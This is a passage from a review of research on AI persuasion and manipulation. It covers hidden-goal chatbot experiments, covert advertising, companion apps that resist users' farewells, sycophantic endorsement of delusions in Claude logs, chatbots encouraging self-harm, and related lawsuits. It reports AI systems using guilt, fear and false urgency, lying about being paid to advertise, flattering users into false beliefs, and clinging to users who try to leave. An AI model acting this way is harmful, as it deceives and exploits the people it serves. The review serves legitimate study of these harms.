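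These results gave reason to doubt that AI's lead over skilled people would extend to actions. The fourth experiment in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* tested this by having Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each try to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to describe what individual donations achieve, which had worked better than general facts in the petition experiments.

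People who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more. The share who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, and those who gave donated about 13p more each.

Linch objects that the paper substantially overstates this result, because a decision about a fraction of a pound may be weak evidence of how people ordinarily give. The money was also a bonus that people had just received. The experiment shows that AI's advantage can extend beyond stated opinions, but it doesn't show that Claude would raise three times as much from people's own savings.

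### What was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated their opinions again, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (could be chance) |

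The AI's effect had fallen by about 85%, and its lead over human persuaders had shrunk to 1.5 points, still more than chance would explain. In the earlier British trials, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. The trials used different models and issues, but together they suggest that a single conversation has a lasting effect much smaller than its immediate one.

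Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much of it participants donated.

The researchers had not registered the follow-up in advance, and many participants did not return. But a change of opinion that lasts for months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. None of the experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect, which matters because many people talk to the same chatbot every day.

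### Strangers, typing

All the conversations took place in text, where a fast writer has the greatest advantage. A canvasser on a doorstep can also use their voice, their face and the fact that they showed up in person. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that earlier research found political messages only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, so moving to speech might not help human persuaders much. But speech would limit how many claims an AI could make in a minute.

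The rules of the experiments also slowed the human persuaders. To keep out AI-generated text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Staff on a real text-message campaign could paste in answers they had prepared. The AI's lead disappeared when the AI had to write at human speed, so faster human persuaders might have narrowed the gap.

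The persuaders and the people they talked to were strangers, so AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom people already trust, such as a friend or a doctor. The participants were again paid volunteers, whereas a campaign or charity would first have to get people's attention. Linch thinks AI persuasion has had less effect in the world than these experiments suggest, and puts AI's overall persuasive ability between that of a typical person and a typical professional. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts the experimental results but argues that nothing comparable has appeared outside the experiments.

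The AI persuaders also had explicit instructions to change people's minds or get them to act, so the experiments don't show how often an ordinary assistant would try to do either.

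## Experiments on manipulation in money, health and personal decisions

In most of the trials described so far, researchers measured how far a chatbot changed people's minds and paid less attention to whether it did so by fair means. In other experiments, researchers test manipulation more directly by giving a chatbot an aim it has to hide from the user. In some, they also count the guilt trips, scare stories and other tactics it uses. Most of these experiments concern everyday decisions, such as where to invest money, which sleep supplement to try or how to deal with criticism at work.

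### Google DeepMind's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran by far the largest of these experiments, testing the company's own model, Gemini 3 Pro. The experiment had 10,101 participants across nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India).

Participants rated their opinion or preference from 0 to 100, learned about the subject, and then gave a second rating. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups. The control group read information cards that favoured one side. The hidden-goal group talked to Gemini for at least five turns, without knowing that its system prompt instructed it to win them over to one side. The prompt also instructed Gemini not to invent facts or deceive them. In the manipulation group, Gemini also had a hidden goal, but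 its instructions were to pursue it with specific manipulative tactics.

Because the cards were one-sided too, the comparison measures how much a conversation adds to slanted reading, not the whole effect of slanted advice.

For each subject, participants made a decision and then had two chances to act on it, one of which cost them money:

- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a riskier one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser about using the same strategy with their own savings. They could also invest a small bonus, such as $1, in the strategy, which might double it or halve it.
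- In the health studies, they chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one of them more powerful but with a higher risk of side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser, or give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply.
- In the policy studies, they considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could sign a petition, or donate part of a bonus to a campaign group.

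The researchers had invented the funds, the supplements and the campaign groups.

To estimate propensity, Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning an out-group, making people doubt their surroundings (such as the news media), making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. A second language model checked every reply in the policy conversations for these cues. Policy was the only subject for which the researchers had validated that model.

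Gemini used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when given only a hidden goal. The most common cues in both groups were appeals to fear and guilt, and the maligning of out-groups. The model had no instructions to use such tactics in the hidden-goal group, so the cues there came either from its attempt to persuade or from the way it sometimes writes regardless of its goal.

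Further tests with simulated users help to separate these explanations. Gemini used a cue in 1.9% of its replies when it only had to help a simulated user decide, 22.3% when it had a hidden goal, and 64.5% when it was also told to manipulate. A hidden goal alone therefore seems to bring out manipulative language. But cues were more than twice as common with simulated users as with real ones, so a developer who tested only on simulated conversations would get a misleading rate.

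The judge also made mistakes. On a validation set with clear positive and negative examples, it matched the experts' labels 95% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it matched lay raters only 57% of the time. When experts reviewed a few of these hard cases, their agreement with the judge was 0.15, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, and their agreement with the lay raters was slightly below zero. Neither 30.3% nor 8.8% is exact, but the difference between them is probably real, since the judge would have to make very different mistakes in the two groups to produce it.

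### More manipulation, often with the same outcome

The percentages below are based on the participant counts that Akbulut and colleagues published. "Changed sides" covers only people who started out leaning the other way. "Became much surer" covers the rest, and means that someone moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and manipulation |
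|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became much surer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed the petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became much surer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
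| Health: became much surer | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial supply | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy studies, Gemini used manipulative cues more than three times as often when instructed to manipulate, but the instructions made no detectable difference to any of the four outcomes. Across all three subjects, the two groups that talked to Gemini differed by more than chance would explain on only three of the twelve outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

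The manipulation group was nonetheless ahead on all twelve outcomes. Three of the differences were detectable (people becoming surer in finance, and both changes of preference in health), while some of the other nine were a tiny fraction of a percentage point. The outcomes overlap, because the same people contributed to several of them, but the pattern fits a small advantage from manipulation better than none. It is unclear how much of that advantage comes from the tactics, since Akbulut and colleagues mention a ban on inventing facts only for the hidden-goal prompt.

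Talking to Gemini had its largest effects on opinions about the two funds. Some of this may have come from good explanation, as the researchers suggest that a conversation let people engage with the technical details of investing more deeply than cards did. They didn't count cues in the finance conversations, so the data can't show how much of the effect came from manipulation.

People's actions changed less than their opinions. Signing petitions and investing the bonus rose by more than chance would explain, but donations and requests for advisers did not, and neither did any of the actions in the health studies.

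Akbulut and colleagues also tested which cues were associated with success. Participants were more likely to move in the direction Gemini was pushing when it maligned an out-group or encouraged them to doubt their surroundings. They were less likely to when it appealed to fear or guilt. The researchers didn't randomise the cues, so this doesn't show that guilt trips backfire. Gemini may have used guilt because someone was already resisting. The researchers ran many such tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they revised these results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

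### Why the health studies and the countries differed

Among people in the health studies who already leaned towards the supplement that Gemini was promoting, 58% became much surer of it after reading the six short cards. Surprisingly, only 50% did after talking to the version of Gemini that had a hidden goal of persuading them.

This seems to be partly because the health cards were unusually persuasive. The finance cards summarised analysts' views and the policy cards summarised search results, but the health cards were supposedly reviews from people who had tried the supplements. In one, the reviewer claimed to have been "out cold in 15 minutes". Among people who initially preferred the other option, the health cards changed 46% of minds, compared with 35% for the finance cards and 31% for the policy cards.

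In the health conversations, participants also gave the hidden-goal version of Gemini only 2.8 out of 5 for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it more repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that the model's safeguards on medical topics made it stick closely to the information in its prompt. Anyone who had tested Gemini only on health would have badly underestimated its effect on financial decisions.

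The results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in only 5 of 12. In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate, consult an adviser or pay for a supplement, even though fewer of them became much surer of their views. But these comparisons include the people who only read cards, and each country had its own set of policies, so they don't show that people in one country are easier to manipulate. They do show that responses to this kind of study differ by country, which is a good reason to test in more than one.

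### Advice designed to steer people towards bad options

In the DeepMind studies, Gemini argued for either the steady fund or the risky one, and neither was obviously a bad choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead gave people one good option and three bad ones. They recruited 233 participants through the Chinese platform WeChat and the British survey site Prolific, and each participant worked through three imaginary situations with GPT-4o.

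Some participants chose products for an imaginary shopper with a fixed budget and a list of needs, such as someone who wanted a fitness tracker. The bad options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was too expensive, and one with a low price but a hidden subscription. Other participants chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. The good option was to deal with it actively, and the bad ones were to withdraw, vent or blame oneself. Everyone rated all four options out of ten before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

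One group talked to a neutral assistant instructed to serve the user's interests. A second group talked to a manipulative version that was told it would earn 100 points for steering the user to a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad ones and none for the good one. A third group talked to a chatbot that had the manipulative version's instructions and a list of manipulation strategies from psychological research.

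| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Manipulative | Manipulative, with strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a bad option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a bad option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 62.3% for the manipulative version and 35.8% for the neutral one. The difference is large either way. But every participant talked to a chatbot, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from harm by the manipulative versions and how much from help by the neutral one. Moves to a bad option also include swaps from one bad option to another.

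Sabour and colleagues stress that the list of strategies added almost nothing, and conclude that a hidden objective is enough to influence people. This overstates what they tested, because the prompt for the simpler version also told it to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities, and gave it the results of a short personality test. It was still a deliberate manipulator, only without the list of strategies, which is different from an assistant that merely has a commercial interest. The hidden-goal group in the DeepMind studies is closer to such an assistant, and its effects ranged from very large in finance to slightly negative in health.

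The third version could have used any strategy on the list, but it mostly used pleasant ones. "Pleasure induction" appeared in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems, while guilt trips appeared in only 2% and 5%. False urgency, a standard sales tactic, appeared in 3% of replies about purchases and almost never elsewhere. A monitoring system that looked mainly for threats and guilt would miss most of this chatbot's manipulation.

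### Conversations that look manipulative and conversations that change minds

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation can spot harmful conversations from their text alone. With a method that could, a company wouldn't need to run an experiment each time it changed a model.

The 1,035 participants in the US and the UK each picked an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness, and discussed it with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. In some groups the chatbot had a hidden harmful aim, such as making the person dependent on it, getting them to share data, or selling them something. In others its hidden aim was to help the person, and in the rest it had no hidden aim. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot knew the participant's background and personality. Before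 and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that paid mental health tools generally work better than free methods.

Shen and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score every conversation with the instructions from several earlier manipulation detectors and related tests. Eight of the nine resulting scores had essentially no correlation with how far people's ratings had moved (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot had been, had a weak correlation of 0.14.

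The researchers had more success when they asked language models to predict each person's new rating from the conversation and their earlier rating. The best model, again GPT-4o, reached a correlation of 0.46 between predicted and actual change. Its typical error was 20 points on the 100-point scale, only slightly less than the error from guessing the average change for every participant, which would have been about 22 points (the standard deviation of the changes). Predictions tended to be most accurate when the chatbot had a harmful aim and knew the person's background, and least accurate when it had a helpful aim and the same information.

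These results support the DeepMind finding that counting tactics is a poor guide to their effects, although the test put the detectors at a disadvantage. It compared their scores with the size of each change regardless of direction, so a participant whom the chatbot annoyed into disagreeing counted as much as one it persuaded. Some of the change must also have been noise, because people don't place a slider at exactly the same point twice. Shen and colleagues point out that the detectors may still recognise manipulative language, as intended. If they do, they can identify process harm even if they can't identify who was influenced.

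### Who was more susceptible?

These studies give only weak evidence about which people are easiest to manipulate. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, people with lower self-esteem were somewhat more likely to switch to bad purchases. Unemployed people and those who trusted AI more also seemed more likely to switch, but these differences could be due to chance. For emotional problems, the clearest result was that people who valued reciprocity and social norms more made better choices. The researchers tested many traits in the same analysis, so one or two apparent links would be likely even if none of the traits mattered. The possible link with trust is consistent with Costello and colleagues' conspiracy trial, although people who trusted AI in that trial were easier to inform as well as easier to mislead.

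Shen and colleagues added each participant's demographic details and personality scores to their prediction models, but this didn't consistently improve the predictions. Traits might still matter in ways the models couldn't detect, but the result doesn't support the idea that a chatbot could identify easy targets from a standard personality profile.

The type of decision mattered more than any trait. Sabour and colleagues found that, averaged over all three chatbots, people moved to a bad option in 49% of decisions about purchases and 32% of those about emotional problems. They suggest that people defer to AI on price and quality but trust their own instincts about feelings and friends. People seemed to become more willing to follow the chatbot's bad advice as they worked through the three emotional problems, though this trend could be due to chance.

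### Whether people noticed, and whether labels helped

Few of the people Sabour and colleagues exposed to manipulation seem to have noticed it. In the purchase scenarios, 87% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative chatbot called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. When asked for general impressions, 13% of those who used the simpler manipulative chatbot made comments suggesting they suspected an ulterior motive. The version with the list of strategies aroused more suspicion, at 29%, but didn't persuade more people. For emotional problems, fewer than 10% voiced suspicion of either manipulative version, not detectably more than for the neutral chatbot. These figures may understate how many people noticed, because the researchers didn't ask them directly.

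Participants in the DeepMind studies were asked directly whether the chatbot had given them a balanced and objective view. In the policy studies, the average answer was 3.7 out of 5 for the hidden-goal version and 3.5 for the version instructed to manipulate, although both argued for one side throughout. The lower score suggests that a few people noticed the manipulation. In finance, people in both groups mostly agreed that the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves.

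Hidden advertising is a more familiar form of covert influence, and it has a simple remedy in labelling, which the law in many countries requires. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT but promoted products. It identified the topic of the conversation and built a profile of the user from what they typed. It then picked one of ten products suited to the topic and mentioned it in its replies wherever it was remotely relevant. A user who asked for help with a cover letter might get one that praised a design website.

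The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They used it for writing and planning tasks, and for a few minutes they could use it however they liked. One group's chatbot had no advertising. Another group's inserted products into its replies without a label. The third group's also did this, but added a "Sponsored" link in the bottom corner of each reply that contained a product. Half of each group used GPT-4o and half used the older GPT-3.5.

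In each group that saw advertising, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands in the replies, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. Several assumed that the chatbot had mentioned a company because it was popular and reliable, and some mistook the product links for sources. Participants rated GPT-4o as more credible and helpful when its replies contained unlabelled advertising than when they contained none. People who noticed the products in this unlabelled version also felt more positively about them than participants in any other group did. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact size of these differences is uncertain.

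About half of the people shown the label never noticed it, and only a handful clicked on it to find out more. Yet participants rated GPT-4o lower with the label than without it on every quality that Tang and colleagues measured, and those in the labelled groups were more sceptical of the chatbot. This suggests that a label can make people more wary, but that a small link in the corner, modelled on those in search engines, is too easy to miss. Nobody had to buy anything, so the experiment didn't test whether the label helped people make better choices.

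Knowing about an influence may not be enough to resist it, either. In Matz and colleagues' advertising experiment, notifying people that an AI had tailored the advertisements made no detectable difference. But users who see a "Sponsored" label learn that someone is paying for the advice, which gives them a better reason to doubt it.

Many of Tang and colleagues' participants tried a different defence and questioned the chatbot. About 18 asked it about the advertising, and others told it to stop. GPT-4o usually dropped the products when someone complained, while GPT-3.5 often failed to. But when one participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise, it said no, and the participant later wrote, "It LIED to me." Users who ask such questions have no guarantee of a true answer, because they are asking the same system that is trying to influence them. The researchers recommend building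 advertising controls into the conversation itself, so that users can ask why they are seeing a product and get a true answer.

Challenging a chatbot may even make it try harder to persuade. In a study of 244 consultants who used a chatbot for their work, the chatbot escalated its rhetoric when users challenged its answers. If this happens often, advising people to question a chatbot will protect them only when they can also check its answers elsewhere.

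### Why the stakes were low

Akbulut and colleagues say that causing real harm in an experiment on people would be indefensible, and ethics boards would not approve a study that cost people their savings. Researchers therefore use small bonuses, invented products and imaginary shoppers, and tell participants the truth at the end. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and illegal activity, and Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a physical or mental illness.

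Some of these precautions probably make people look easier to influence than they are. Someone with $1 at stake may follow advice that they would check carefully if their pension were at stake. Participants also had little chance to check the advice. The funds and supplements had no reputation, and Akbulut and colleagues didn't let participants leave the browser window, so nobody could look up reviews or discover that the products didn't exist.

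Other precautions work in the opposite direction, because the researchers limited how aggressively the chatbots could behave. Akbulut and colleagues say they could prompt the model to be more adversarial with simulated users than would have been acceptable with real people. As in the opinion trials, participants also had only short conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot, which had no long-standing trust to exploit.

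Nobody knows whether these biases cancel out, so the finding that 62% changed funds doesn't reliably predict what people would do with their own savings. The exclusions matter most for the people who might be at greatest risk. Someone who is depressed, badly in debt or desperate for a cure has more reason than a healthy volunteer to follow a chatbot's advice. Researchers can't ethically try to manipulate such people, so evidence about them has to come from records of how they use chatbots in their own lives.

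## What chat logs, audits and case reports show about assistants and companions

In the experiments on persuasion and manipulation, researchers told a chatbot which side to argue or which option to push. To learn how chatbots behave without an experimenter's instructions, researchers have to observe products in ordinary use. An audit, in which researchers talk to a product and record its replies, shows how it behaves but not whether it harms anyone. Logs of real conversations show how often something happens but rarely what caused it. Lawsuits and clinical reports describe far more serious harm, including deaths, but they don't show how common it is and seldom establish whether the chatbot caused it.

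### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so their makers gain when users stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what these apps do when a user tries to leave. They first checked whether people say goodbye to a chatbot, since they could simply close the app. In records from three chatbots, between 12% and 23% of conversations contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones.

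The researchers then audited six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The paper's abstract calls these "real farewells", but no real users took part in the audit. Two people read the companions' replies to 200 farewells per app and marked those that used emotional pressure to keep the user talking.

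Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies did so. PolyBuzz had the highest rate at 59%, followed by Talkie (57%), Replika (31%), Character.ai (26.5%) and Chai (13.5%). The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental wellbeing, never did. Including it would lower the average to about 31%. Its record also shows that a companion app can let users leave without such replies.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the other apps' clingy replies came from training, from developers' instructions or from neither. On three of the apps, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and users write many of Character.ai's characters. Some of the replies may therefore have come from characters written to be clingy.

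To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion built for the experiment. Each participant then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. They could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

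| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user and will suffer alone | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
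| Hints that it has something more to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Acts out physically holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Carries on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. The paper's headline claim is that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times, measured by the number of messages people sent. The increase is so large partly because people who got a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

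Much of this extra engagement was reluctant. In a sample of participants who wrote again after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. More than 40% answered politely, including one who offered to come back "after 8:00 pm EST". People's own ratings suggest that curiosity kept them talking when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and that anger prompted some of the extra messages. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In another experiment, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

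These results support calling the hint manipulation, because it gave people no reason for staying that they could assess. But an extra minute with a chatbot is a very small harm. The researchers didn't test the effect of getting such replies every night for a year.

People who read the needy or physically restraining replies were more inclined to quit, criticise the app to others and think the company deserved to be sued. The hint, which had kept people longest, had none of these effects. Participants judged a single message from a fictional app, so the results may not predict real cancellations. If they do, a company that responds to complaints would remove the needy and restraining replies but keep the hint.

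### Distorted beliefs and borrowed decisions in conversations with Claude

Claude is a general assistant, and people use it mostly for work and study. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with it during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could leave someone "disempowered":

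- **Reality distortion:** the user comes away with false beliefs, for instance because Claude confirmed a suspicion that had no basis.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets Claude decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user lets Claude make personal decisions or write personal messages, and acts in ways that don't reflect their own values.

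One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as technical work, and a stronger version rated each kind of distortion in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Transcripts seldom show what someone truly values or what they did afterwards, so the ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment rather than actual harm.

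Severe cases were rare, occurring in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgement distortion and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases of each kind occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software development. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion at Claude's rate, but other chatbots may have very different rates.

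In the severe cases of reality distortion, Claude mostly endorsed users' claims and seldom invented falsehoods. A user would suggest that they had a divine mission, or that relatives or government agents were persecuting them, and Claude would agree emphatically, sometimes with the single word "CONFIRMED". The user then added to the story and asked again. In conversations about relationships, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and drafted messages that users seem to have sent word for word.

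The researchers found signs in 0.048% of conversations that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and signs in 0.018% that the user had acted against their own values. Several people who had sent messages Claude had written regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets taking a chatbot's advice may never return to the chatbot to say so.

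Anthropic says that these users were not "passively manipulated", because they asked Claude for verdicts and scripts and it provided them. That distinguishes them from people targeted by a chatbot with a hidden goal, but Claude may still have manipulated them. El-Sayed and colleagues include excessive agreement among their mechanisms of manipulation, and a user who asks "am I crazy?" is requesting an honest answer rather than agreement.

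### Ratings and the trend over time

Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got more favourable ratings than average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that the user had acted on Claude's moral judgements or scripts, but stayed above average when the user seemed to have acted on false beliefs. Training on ratings like these could reward a model for misleading its users, as theorists had predicted and the GPT-4o update had suggested.

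The researchers then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best. Picking from more replies didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. The reward model therefore didn't favour such answers, as users appeared to, but training with it wouldn't have removed them either.

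In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matches the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but the increase was spread over several months. People also talked more about relationships and other high-risk subjects, but this can't fully explain the increase, because the rates rose within those subjects too.

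Sharma and colleagues can't say what caused the rise. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. They may also have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes as models improved, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The sample contains conversations that users chose to rate, so the rise might not have occurred in Claude's conversations as a whole.

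### Emotional reliance and long-term use

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for emotional support vary with what researchers count. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. In Britain, an estimated 8% of adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. Anthropic classed only 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional. That figure is compatible with the others because it measures a share of conversations rather than of people, and someone who uses a chatbot for emotional support can have many more conversations with it about work.

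Strong dependence seems to be much rarer. Sharma and colleagues found severe emotional attachment in about 1 in 1,200 conversations with Claude, and severe reliance in about 1 in 2,500. Some users treated Claude as a husband or girlfriend, with anniversaries and a shared history, but it served even more often as a substitute therapist. Others consulted it before almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first. Among people with moderate or severe reliance, about a quarter had lost or rejected all other support. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether Claude had gradually replaced these people's friends or the friends were already gone.

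The same uncertainty affects research on heavy use. The Behavioural Insights Team (2025), a British organisation that applies behavioural research to policy, reports that people who use chatbots more each day tend to be lonelier, more dependent on them and less sociable, but says solid conclusions are a long way off. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may use chatbots more because they have nobody else to talk to.

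De Freitas and colleagues also found in earlier research that AI companions can relieve loneliness. In a randomised trial that Moore and colleagues cite, people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a therapy chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. But a companion could comfort someone in the short term and still make them less likely to look for human company over a year. Testing that would mean following the same people for a long time, ideally with some randomly assigned to use the chatbot less.

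### Chat logs from people who developed delusions

Moore and colleagues studied severe cases, which a random sample would rarely contain. They collected chat logs from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that they had suffered psychological harm connected with a chatbot. Some came through a support group, and some had already appeared in the press. The logs held 391,562 messages, so they used a language model to label them with 28 categories. On a sample of 560 messages, the model's labels matched those of human readers almost as well as the readers' labels matched one another.

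More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Of the users' messages, 15.5% showed delusional thinking. When a user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases it encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, it encouraged those thoughts about a third of the time. One user, who believed that the chatbot was alive and that OpenAI was committing genocide, died by suicide during a conversation with it.

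These percentages describe 19 unusual cases and do not measure how often chatbot use leads to delusions. Moore and colleagues excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion, and they had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, whom chatbots might flatter just as much.

The researchers also found that conversations tended to go on much longer after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest or friendship. Moore and colleagues say that such messages may keep people talking, or that people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to produce them. They add that safeguards may weaken as a conversation gets longer.

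Clinical reports are still few. Moore and colleagues cite a case study of one patient and a review of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. Such notes record what a patient told a clinician and how the clinician interpreted it, but usually don't include the patient's conversations with the chatbot.

### What the lawsuits allege, and what courts have decided

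The best-known lawsuit concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in 2024 after forming a close attachment to chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. She alleged that it had failed to prevent a relationship that drew her son away from his family, and that it hadn't responded adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). According to court documents, a chatbot was urging him to "come home" to it in the moments before his death.

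Other families made related claims against Character.AI and, later, OpenAI:

- The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in 2025. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods. OpenAI has said that it takes safety seriously, and it has introduced parental controls.
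- Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old who worked in cybersecurity, alleges that a chatbot confirmed his delusion that he had invented faster-than-light travel, according to *Fatal deception*, an article about chatbots used as therapists.
- A Californian man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, as described in Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*.
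- Washenko (2026), in *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI*, describes a claim that the company's chatbot did too little to prevent a suicide.

The number of lawsuits is growing. Two legal groups filed seven against OpenAI in November 2025. One of the groups, now called Tech Justice Law, announced three more in October 2026, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

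These are all allegations. A complaint gives one side's account and quotes the most damaging passages from what may be thousands of messages. Moore and colleagues' work is some evidence that such conversations happen, because they read full logs and journalists had investigated the events behind some of them. But a log can confirm what a chatbot wrote, not that the person would have been safe if it had written something else.

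In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The agreement isn't a finding that the chatbots caused any death, since companies may settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. IBTimes UK's *Google and AI Firm Settle Contentious Teen Suicide Lawsuit* wrongly calls it a "final verdict". It also says that courts had reportedly rejected attempts by Character.AI to defeat some of the claims on free-speech grounds. Such a ruling lets a case continue but doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

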